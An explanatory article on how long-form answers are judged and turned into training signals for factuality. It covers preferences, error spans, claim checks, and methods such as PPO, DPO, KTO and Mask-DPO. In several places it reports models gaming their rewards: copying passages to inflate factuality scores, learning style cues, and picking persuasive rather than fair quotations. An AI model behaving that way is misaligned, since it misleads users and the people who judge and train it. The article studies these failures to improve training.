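# Judging long answers for factuality: checking claims and marking errors versus choosing between whole answers

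## How judgements of long answers become training signals

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further on feedback, which consists of judgements of their answers by people or other models. A one-word answer is easy to judge because it is either right or wrong. A long-form answer, which runs to a paragraph or more, makes many factual claims and often gets only some of them right. A judge can choose the better of two such answers, mark the wrong passages in an answer, or split an answer into single claims and check each one against evidence. Researchers have trained models on all three kinds of judgement, but it is still unclear which improves factuality most.

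Suppose someone asks which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won, and for what. A model writes:

> Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation. She won the 1911 prize in medicine for discovering polonium and radium. Warsaw, where she was born, stands on the Vistula.

One word here is wrong: the 1911 prize was in chemistry. The last sentence is true, but nobody asked about Warsaw.

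### Three ways to judge it

A second answer to the same question might read, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, one in physics in 1903 and one in chemistry in 1911." This answer has no errors, but it leaves out what the prizes were for, which was half the question. A reasonable person could prefer either answer, and the training data would record only which one they chose. This is a whole-answer preference, a judgement of which of two complete answers to the same question is better, with no reason tied to any place in the text.

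An annotator marking errors would instead label "in medicine" as a factual error and the Warsaw sentence as irrelevant. Each marked stretch of text is an error span, which records the error's location and type.

To check claims, someone first has to rewrite the answer as atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information:

1. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. (supported)
2. She shared the 1903 physics prize. (supported)
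3. The 1903 prize was for research on radiation. (supported)
4. Her 1911 prize was in medicine. (unsupported)
5. Her 1911 prize was for discovering polonium and radium. (supported)
6. She was born in Warsaw. (supported)
7. Warsaw stands on the Vistula. (supported)

In practice, the verifier is usually a program, typically a language model with retrieved documents, that labels each claim supported or unsupported. Here the evidence supports six of the seven claims, so the answer's factual precision (supported claims divided by all claims) is 6/7, or about 0.86. The Warsaw sentence contains two filler claims, which are supported claims that do not address the question. Cutting that sentence would improve the answer but lower its precision to 4/5, or 0.80.

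### From judgement to updated model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Later work often takes their method as its starting point. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, so that it responded in roughly the right form. They then sampled several answers to the same question, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. Contractors ranked between four and nine of these answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise preferences.

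The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. They trained it to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. Finally, they updated the policy, the language model being trained, so that it wrote answers with higher scores.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to judge every answer produced during training. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, but the final stage of training used another 31,000 with no human labels. A reward model can be wrong about text unlike anything in its training data, so developers usually penalise the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Once the policy has improved,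 developers can sample from it again and repeat the cycle.

Some training methods don't use a learned reward model. A verifier that counts supported claims produces a number that can serve as the reward. Developers can also turn judgements into preference pairs and train on them directly.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) set out to reproduce five factuality methods. Each method uses one of four algorithms or a close variant of one. The important difference here is what each algorithm takes as input.

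- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes answers that the policy has just written, each with a numerical reward. It limits how far one update can usefully move the policy, and it relies on a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes a group of fresh answers to the same question, with a reward for each. It compares every answer with the group's average and so needs no value model.
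- DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov and colleagues, takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to one question. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, takes single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. It needs no pairs, though developers can break *n* existing pairs into 2*n* examples for it.

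The same claim scores can be used to train a policy with PPO, GRPO, DPO or KTO. If the policy writes four answers to a question, with factual precision of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, PPO can use those scores directly. GRPO subtracts the mean (0.7) and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.14). This gives the first answer a weight of about 1.4, the middle two zero and the last about −1.4, so training pushes the policy towards the first answer and away from the last. For DPO, the four answers form six pairs, five of which have a winner, because the two answers at 0.7 tie. KTO needs a cut-off for which answers count as desirable, and if that is set at the mean, only the first answer does.

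PPO and GRPO normally run online, which means the policy keeps writing new answers during training and each must be scored as it arrives. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question. People can't judge answers that quickly, so online training needs either a reward model that imitates them or a fast verifier. DPO and KTO usually run offline, on judged answers that developers collect beforehand. This gives people more time to judge, but the data can become outdated, since the policy may write less and less like the old answers as it changes. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which uses KTO, addresses this by periodically drawing new samples from the model being trained.

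### Four choices inside every method

It is tempting to set "preferences" against "fine-grained feedback" or "claim-level rewards" as though each were a single ingredient. Each involves at least four choices:

1. the unit judged (a pair of whole answers, a span or sentence, an atomic claim);
2. the criterion (overall quality, or factuality alone);
3. who judges, and with what evidence in front of them;
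4. where in the text the reward lands.

Comparisons often change several features of the feedback and rewards at once. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the same group of workers gave two kinds of feedback on long answers. For the first, they compared pairs of answers, weighing every error they could find, and training placed one reward on the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For the second, they marked spans of irrelevant text and factual error and noted missing information, and training gave a separate reward for each kind of error, at the end of each sub-sentence, sentence or whole answer. The unit, the criterion and the location therefore all changed. If the model trained on the second kind of feedback makes fewer factual errors, we cannot tell from this comparison alone which change was responsible.

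The same paper contains a cleaner test, though it concerns toxicity. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the training that used the same automatic toxicity detector and differed mainly in where they placed the reward. One scored the finished text once, at the end. The other ran the detector after every sentence and rewarded that sentence by how much it had changed the running score. The worst of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The same may not hold for factual errors, since a detector can score toxicity from the text alone.

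Scores for individual claims can also be combined into a preference between whole answers. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) extracted atomic claims from each answer, scored them, and preferred the answer with the higher average score. Ten sampled biographies of one person produced up to 45 pairs for DPO, excluding ties. *FLAME* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) also checked claims, but for its factuality pair it used only the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) built about 3,700 pairs from claim checks for a DPO baseline.

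Turning judgements of individual claims into a preference between whole answers loses much of the detail. In the Curie example, the rival answer is preferred because its precision is 1 and the longer answer's is 0.86. The DPO pair still includes the words "in medicine" in the rejected answer, but doesn't mark them as the error. Training lowers the probability of the whole longer answer, including its six correct claims, relative to the rival.

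A judge can also compare two whole answers on their facts alone. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a language model reads a preferred and a rejected answer and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the rejected one agrees with the preferred one on the facts. In a second version, the judge also has the document the question is based on and scores the rejected answer's accuracy against it. The document lets the judge catch errors in details that the preferred answer never mentions. Comparing the two Curie answers exposes "medicine" as an error, because the other answer has "chemistry" in the same place. If the longer answer had instead attributed the 1903 prize to the discovery of X-rays, the other answer would not help, and the judge would need the document or its own knowledge.

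The criterion can change within one project even when labellers judge whole answers throughout. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A model trained on the training rankings has learned from whole-answer preferences that were not based on factuality alone, so its mistakes are poor evidence about what factuality-only preferences could do.

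The algorithm also doesn't determine how the reward is distributed within an answer. The simpler form of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same training signal. DeepSeekMath also tests a form, for mathematics, that gives a reward after each reasoning step. A token's signal is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it. Huang and Chen apply KTO both to the whole answer and to each sentence, treating the sentence as a completion of the question plus everything before it. KTO makes this easy because it doesn't need pairs, and a sentence halfway through an answer has no obvious alternative to pair it with.

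| Training scheme | Unit judged | Criterion | Judge and evidence | Where the signal lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked whole answers | Overall quality, helpfulness first | Contractors | End of the answer |
| Wu and colleagues, preferences | Pairs of whole answers | All errors together | Workers with supplied passages | End of the answer |
| Wu and colleagues, error spans | Spans, plus missing information | Each kind of error separately | Workers with supplied passages | End of each segment |
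| Tian and colleagues | Atomic claims | Factuality | Wikipedia, or the model's own confidence | Whole answers, in pairs |
| Huang and Chen | Atomic claims | Factuality | Verifier with retrieved documents | Whole answer and each sentence |

### Truth in the world and support in a source

The list of checked claims above depends on the assumption that the evidence covers every claim. Suppose the verifier has only an encyclopedia article about Marie Curie, and the article never mentions the Vistula. The verifier would then label claim 7 unsupported, and precision would drop from 6/7 to 5/7, although neither the answer nor the facts have changed. An unsupported claim may be false or merely unconfirmed, and the label does not separate the two. An incorrect source can also lead the verifier to mark a false claim as supported.

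The choice of source can change scores substantially. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in model-written biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for the methods that gave long answers. Passages from the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Sometimes a developer wants to know whether an answer is supported by a source. A summary should stick to the document, so a true fact from elsewhere is still an error in it. Ouyang and colleagues measured this separately, as the rate at which a model adds information absent from the input, and found 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. They measured truth about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Wu and colleagues' category of factual error concerns support, because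 their workers used the supplied passages to mark facts as incorrect or unverifiable.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no source. They turned each claim into a question, sampled the model's answer 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This works to the extent that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and they cite earlier research as evidence that it does. But the score measures consistency, so a wrong date gets the maximum score if the model gives it all 20 times.

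## The case for choosing between whole answers

The judge who chooses between two whole answers may be a paid contractor, the user who asked the question, or another language model. Some interfaces allow ties or have the judge rate how much better the winner is. Language models can favour an answer because of its position, so developers often run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

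### From choices to scores

A reward model has to give each answer a score, but the data contain only winners and losers. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

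P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between two scores, so equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the derivation: multiply together the probabilities of all the choices, take the logarithm and reverse the sign. Each pair then contributes

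loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the judge preferred the shorter of the two answers about Marie Curie, but the reward model scored it 0.2 and the longer one 1.2. The model then gave the judge's choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the short answer's score up and the longer one's down, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 on each. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31 and the gradient 0.27, so pairs that the model already orders correctly affect training less. The reward model computes its scores from the text, so each correction also shifts the scores of similar answers, including ones that nobody has compared. DPO uses the same loss, but its score is a multiple of the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the model the policy started from.

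The formula doesn't allow for ties, though developers can count a tie as half a win for each side. It also assumes that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, which people don't always do. And it combines all of an answer's qualities into one number.

### What a judge can weigh

Anyone who marks errors must first decide what counts as one. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) listed ten types, from harmful content to self-contradiction, and asked crowdworkers to look for them in model outputs. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Six of the ten error types lowered the overall scores, and the other four each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs. Raters without the list therefore reacted to every listed type that was common enough to measure. The study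 used ratings rather than choices between pairs, but a judge choosing between two answers can also use their own criteria, and can penalise a fault that nobody thought to list.

A judge who compares whole answers can also consider how serious each error is. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and two answers each make ten claims, nine of them correct. One gives ten times the right dose, and the other gives the wrong year for the drug's first sale. Both have a factual precision of 0.9, but a sensible judge would pick the one with the wrong year. The designer of a claim-based score could weight claims by importance, but would have to work out those weights for questions that haven't been asked yet.

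The training data record only which answer won, not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies, describes one policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and a steadier one that averages 0.85. The erratic policy wins about 70% of their comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts it first however much data there is, despite its lower average. In the same way, a language model that is usually flawless but occasionally very bad could outrank one that is consistently good.

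Relevance, completeness and coherence are a stronger argument for choosing between whole answers, because they are properties of the whole answer. The short Curie answer leaves out the reasons for the prizes, and it contains no phrase that an annotator could mark for the omission. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as wholes and sometimes sentence by sentence. On relevance, their agreement was 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On correctness, they agreed more when rating sentences. The likely reason is that a sentence's relevance depends on the text around it, while a reader can often check a fact on its own. The physicians were again rating answers rather than choosing between them, but the same reason applies to choices.

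Finally, a judge can choose between answers even when no reference text exists. In *Search Arena* (2025), by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, people put their own questions to pairs of models with web search and voted for the better answer. Simple factual lookups made up only 19.3% of the prompts. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance, which need facts but also more than a list of them. Because the voters had written the questions, they also knew what they wanted the answers for, which they couldn't have learned from a reference document.

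### Choices with the evidence attached

Few judges can spot a wrong date in an unfamiliar subject. Two early projects dealt with this by making the model show its evidence. For factual questions, choosing between whole answers still works best when the model does this.

The first was OpenAI's WebGPT, for which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write long answers citing them. Judges then compared two answers, each with its quotations. They had to decide whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but didn't have to research the subject themselves. In the full procedure, they rated the sources, labelled each claim for support and relevance, and compared the answers on several criteria before making an overall choice. The instructions ranked unsupported information as the first consideration in that choice,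 ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. For most of the project, though, judges had to complete the earlier steps in only a tenth of comparisons.

The researchers trained the reward model only on the judges' final choices, from about 16,000 comparisons. They also tried having it predict some of the other labels, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. They measured accuracy as agreement with the judges' choices, so this result does not show whether the extra labels would have made it better at recognising errors.

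WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. In another test, with the citations removed, new judges given minimal instructions preferred its answers to Reddit's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's GopherCite. The system attached one quotation to each answer, and software ensured that it matched the source exactly. Raters marked whether each of two answers was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then chose between the answers. Unlike WebGPT's reward model, GopherCite's learned from both the marks and the choices, using 33,242 pairs of answers.

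Picking the answer that a reward model scored highest out of 64, instead of taking the first, raised the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 50% to 80% on short factual questions, and from 36% to 58% on questions that needed an explanation. This is good evidence that judgements of whole answers can improve support when the judge has a quotation to read. It doesn't show how much the choices between answers contributed, because the reward model was also trained directly on the support labels.

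A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, where raters found 59% of its answers supported and plausible but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence. WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were true 75% of the time. Nakano and colleagues partly credit their emphasis on reliable sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. The two systems also used different models and tests, so the gap only weakly suggests that the quality of the evidence matters as much as its presence.

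Nakano and colleagues also warned that their method rewards a model for choosing quotations that judges find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. Later data from Search Arena give some reason for concern. Users' votes were associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (a Bradley-Terry coefficient of 0.273) as with citations that supported their claims (0.285). The analysis is correlational, and these were ordinary users who had not been told to open the links.

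Experts may behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed choices by researchers and doctoral-level annotators who had access to the cited sources. They tended to prefer answers that had fewer citations but drew on a wider range of sources. In the smaller of the two datasets, they also penalised citations that didn't match the reference list. But Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so we can't tell how much checking the experts did.

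### How style dilutes accuracy

Suppose two answers differ in accuracy and style, and a judge picks the more accurate one with probability σ(a + b), where σ is the logistic function, *a* is the effect of accuracy and *b* is the effect of style. The style effect is negative when the less accurate answer reads better. A judge can easily miss one wrong date in a long answer, and annotators making preference judgements in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) covered only about 58% of the words, so suppose *a* is small, say 0.3. If the styles are equally appealing, *b* is 0 and the judge picks the more accurate answer with probability 0.57. If the less accurate answer has the better style and *b* is −1, the probability drops to 0.33.

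The effect on a dataset depends on whether style and accuracy are correlated. Suppose first that they are unrelated, so that *b* is 1 in half the pairs and −1 in the other half. The more accurate answer then wins 56% of the time on average. That lead could easily vanish by chance in 100 comparisons, but it almost certainly won't in 10,000, because the effects of style average out as the data grows.

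Now suppose the less accurate answer has the better style in 80% of pairs. The more accurate answer then wins only 42% of the time. Because this is a bias, collecting 10,000 comparisons only makes the 42% estimate more precise. With these numbers, the more accurate answer starts to lose more often than it wins once the less accurate answer has the better style in about 63% of pairs.

Hosking and colleagues found a case where an answer's style does seem to be related to how many errors it contains. They prompted models to answer cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. The cautious answers had fewer errors than ordinary ones, possibly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they had more.

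Developers can correct for style where they can measure it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French chatbot-comparison site, adds the difference in each presentation feature to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the effect of style separately. Each chatbot's adjusted score still doesn't reflect skill alone, because it includes the effect of any style that nobody measured.

A reward model has a harder task, since it often scores an answer without any evidence. The text shows whether the wording is confident, but not whether a date is right. If judges usually chose the better-written answer, the reward model can predict their choices well from the writing alone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to use such surface cues, which did predict the preferred answer in its training data. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons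 made their reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices, but part of what it learned to predict may have been the judges' taste in style.

A judge can choose the better answer for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the reasons that model judges gave with critiques written by people. Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave flawed reasons for 26% and 34% of their correct choices, respectively. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and picked the first for its structure. A human critic had picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors, but the two choices would produce identical training data.

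### Instructing the judge and supplying evidence

Defenders of whole-answer choices can reply that the problem is how developers ask judges to choose. Developers who want to measure factuality should tell judges to choose on that basis and give them evidence to check the answers against. In the formula, the instructions should bring *b* closer to zero and the evidence should raise *a*.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested something close to this. They generated pairs of long factual answers, inserted errors into one answer in each pair, and measured how often a judge picked the other. GPT-4o did so 63% of the time when simply asked to select the better text. A longer prompt, which also had it write its own answer for comparison, raised this to 78%. The simple request combined with a tool that checked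 facts by web search raised it to 81%. Non-expert human annotators scored about 77%, excluding ties. If we treat these figures as values of σ(a + b), the tool raised the total pull towards the accurate answer from about 0.5 to about 1.45.

So the reply is a strong one, and a better prompt alone could have produced much of the gain. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and nothing in the design made the faulty answers more persuasive. The test mostly covers cases where style is unrelated to accuracy, and we don't know how well the same judges would do when the less accurate answer is usually the more assertive one.

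The checking tool also split each answer into atomic facts and searched for evidence on each. The judge then read the results and decided which facts mattered most, which keeps the main advantage of judging the whole answer. But the preference pair doesn't include the findings on individual facts, and much of what human judges do is lost in the same way. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) points out that they have to read two long answers closely to choose between them, but this produces only one training pair.

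## The case for marking errors in the text

Annotators who mark errors record what was wrong with an answer and where, which a preference between whole answers does not show. Most experiments supply both kinds of information together, so a model trained on marked errors can outperform one trained on preferences even if the locations did not help.

### Three kinds of error, each with its own reward model

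Wu and colleagues tested their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), on ambiguous factual questions, such as when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. A good answer has to mention both that France began secretly shipping supplies in 1775 and that it signed an alliance in 1778. The human-written answers averaged about 65 words. Each question came with Wikipedia passages containing relevant facts, which made the task closer to reading comprehension than to recall. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google model, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Workers then marked the errors in its answers to create a dataset called QA-Feedback.

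The workers looked for three things:

- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent;
- facts that the passages contradicted or didn't mention;
- information that was in the passages but missing from the answer.

Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers recorded irrelevance by sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons), factual errors by sentence, and missing information once for the whole answer.

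Workers could give a stretch of text only one label, and irrelevance took priority over factual error. If the Curie answer had put Warsaw on the Danube, a worker following the instructions would have marked the digression as irrelevant and left the false fact unrecorded. Workers labelled 76% of the marked spans as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and only 24% as factual errors. When the researchers trained the factuality reward model, they skipped sentences marked only for irrelevance, since nobody had checked those facts. The model therefore learned mainly from text that belonged in the answer and may be less reliable on digressions.

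The relevance reward model takes the question and the answer as input and scores each sub-sentence +1 or −1. The factuality model also takes the passages as input and scores each sentence +1 or −1. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score, and the researchers trained it on pairs of answers. Workers had corrected each answer they marked, so the researchers sampled new answers and ranked them by how much passage information they shared with the corrected version. They used the same loss as for ordinary preferences. So Fine-Grained RLHF still compares whole answers, but only on completeness.

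PPO then needs a reward for every token *t* that the policy writes:

r(t) = Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ(t) − β · log(P(t) / P₀(t))

Here *k* runs over the three error types. Rₖ(t) is the score of the segment that ends at *t*, or zero if no segment of that type ends there. The weights wₖ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model assign to the token, so the last term, with β set to 0.3, penalises drift from the starting model.

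Suppose the reward models classify every part of the longer Curie answer correctly. The sentence with "in medicine" is relevant but false, so its last token gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The Warsaw sentence gets 0.5 for being true, but its two commas split it into three irrelevant sub-sentences, which together get −0.9. Its total is −0.4, so the true digression gets twice the penalty of the false statement, partly because of its punctuation.

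The weights also affect when guessing raises the expected reward. If a relevant sentence with no commas has a 20% chance of passing the factuality check, its expected factuality reward is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3, which cancels its relevance reward. Ignoring the drift penalty and completeness, the policy therefore does better on average by writing the sentence than by leaving it out whenever the chance is above 20%.

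### Fine-grained training against preference training

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a second policy on the same workers' whole-answer preferences. The table gives the automatic scores on the test set. Relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model passed, and factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality model passed. The last two rows come from a separate experiment in which the researchers changed only the weight on relevance.

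| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Whole-answer preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

With the standard weights, fine-grained training raised factuality scores about twice as much as preference training did. But these scores come from the reward models that fine-grained training optimised, while preference training optimised a different one, so fine-grained training was almost guaranteed some advantage.

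The human evaluation is better evidence. Workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and found the fewest factual errors after fine-grained training, more after preference training, and the most in the starting model's answers. On completeness, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 19.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model's in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The overall result was closer, with 61 wins for the fine-grained model (30.5%) and 49 losses (24.5%). Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Still, the preference-trained model did not come out ahead overall, even though it was trained directly on overall preferences.

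The weights matter as much as the method. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered factuality to 0.760, so a developer who had started with that setting would have concluded that preference training gives the more factual model. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raised factuality to 0.860 and made answers nearly 50% longer than at 0.4. The researchers read 30 examples and found that the longer answers included more material from the passages. Copied sentences are easy to support, so the factuality score partly measured how much the model copied.

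Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time and scored the results on a separate development set, where fine-grained training with all the reward models reached a factuality score of 0.825.

- Without the factuality reward, the score fell to 0.640, well below the starting model's 0.735. The policy answered questions directly, made little use of the passages and invented a lot.
- Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer and copied heavily from the passages. Completeness shot up from 0.266 to 0.742, but factuality fell to 0.771, which is hard to square with its rise when the researchers merely lowered the relevance weight.
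- Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly factual (0.799) but left out information that the question called for.

The rewards evidently conflict. During training, the relevance score rose quickly and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. A single preference doesn't show these trade-offs, while separate rewards let a developer adjust them.

The ablation shows that each criterion has an effect, but it provides little evidence about the effect of where rewards are placed, because the remaining rewards stayed at the ends of their segments in every version. To isolate that effect, the researchers could have added up the three scores and given the policy the total at the final token. They made that kind of comparison only for toxicity.

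### Whether the location of a reward matters

In theory, PPO might not need rewards placed close to the errors, because its value model estimates after every token how much reward is still to come. If the value model has learned that answers with wrong facts score badly, its estimate drops when the policy writes that Curie's second Nobel Prize was in "medicine", and PPO lowers that word's probability even though the reward arrives only at the end. A perfect value model would find the error without the annotator marking it, but a real one can do this only for errors it can detect. Detecting that the prize was actually in chemistry takes either knowledge or a careful reading of the passages. Wu and colleagues also used value models smaller than their policies because of limited memory. Rewards placed close to the errors may have helped partly by making up for weak value models.

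In their toxicity experiment, GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a detector scored the result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The single reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, and the reward for each sentence *j* was:

reward(j) = toxicity(sentences 1 to j−1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose the running toxicity of a three-sentence text is 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5. Taking the score before the first sentence as zero, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The single reward would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added, so the two totals always differ by 1. Both schemes therefore rank finished texts in the same order, and only the timing of the reward differs.

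Toxicity was 0.192 before training and fell faster with the sentence rewards, to 0.081 against 0.130 with the single reward. But the researchers tuned each run separately to get similarly fluent text, and ended up with a drift penalty (β) of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They had found that a stronger penalty makes text more fluent but leaves it more toxic, so the weaker penalty could account for part of the gap in toxicity. On its own, the weaker penalty should also have made the text less fluent, yet the model with sentence rewards wrote more fluent text, with a perplexity (how poorly another model predicts the text, where lower is better) of 9.77 against 11.75. So knowing the location probably did help. The experiment doesn't show how much it would help in a long answer, because it capped each text at 48 tokens, perhaps two or three sentences.

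### Sentence labels in offline training

For factual errors, the best test of location comes from DPO, which has no value model. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, start from the problem that a preferred answer usually contains some false sentences and a rejected one some true sentences, and DPO raises or lowers them all together. Its score for an answer *y* to a question *x* is β times a sum over the answer's sentences:

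log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = Σᵢ log(π(sᵢ | x, earlier sentences) / π₀(sᵢ | x, earlier sentences))

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. Mask-DPO keeps only the terms for sentences labelled correct in the preferred answer and for sentences labelled incorrect in the rejected answer. The rest of the loss is unchanged.

The mask keeps all of the short Curie answer, since it has no errors. In the longer answer it keeps only the sentence about the 1911 prize, so training no longer makes the correct statements around it less likely. But the mask works on whole sentences, so training makes the true words "for discovering polonium and radium" less likely along with the error "in medicine". Training doesn't penalize the Warsaw sentence, because it is true and Mask-DPO has no label for irrelevance.

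The labels came from ANAH-v2, a model that detects false sentences, so no person had to mark anything. Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They paired the answer with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. Then they trained one copy of Llama with the mask and one without. To check that training hadn't just exploited ANAH-v2's mistakes, they also scored the results with FActScore, which splits answers into atomic claims and checks each one. Both columns give the percentage of correct sentences or claims.

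| Llama 3.1 8B | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 |

This comparison holds the judge and the criterion fixed and changes only which sentences count in the loss. It is imperfect because the mask leaves fewer terms in each sum, which changes how strongly the same β constrains the policy. But it is the most direct evidence that knowing where the factual errors are helps, and it also suggests how much. By either measure, ordinary DPO, whose pairs don't mark where the errors are, produced about two-thirds of the total improvement, and the mask added the remaining third. So a preference between whole answers can provide much of the benefit, as long as the preference is about factuality.

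The choice of training answers had a larger effect than the mask. When Gu and colleagues took the answers from a different model, Mask-DPO's ANAH-v2 score dropped from 77.53 to 59.43. They also tried showing Llama a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The score after training was 39.43, lower than before training, even though the document should have made the pairs better. Gu and colleagues suspect the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. Training may also have pushed the model to state details it could only have got from the document. The number of false sentences in its answers rose from 476 to 1,347 and the number of true ones from 461 to 877, as would happen if the model had learned to state more than it knew.

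A higher share of correct claims can also come from saying less. Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO on biographies, which were not in its training data, and FActScore rose from 30.29% to 39.39%. Incorrect claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2 on average, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, which trains on pairs of whole answers, reached 37.97% on the same model, with an average of 15.9 correct claims. A reader who wants detail might well prefer the biographies from Tian and colleagues' method.

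*FactAlign* applies KTO to whole answers and to single sentences. It labels a whole answer desirable if its F1@100, the harmonic mean of factual precision and recall, exceeds 0.75. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 100, capped at 1, which favours very long answers. The longer Curie answer has six supported claims, so its recall is 0.06 and its F1@100 is about 0.11, despite its precision of 0.86.

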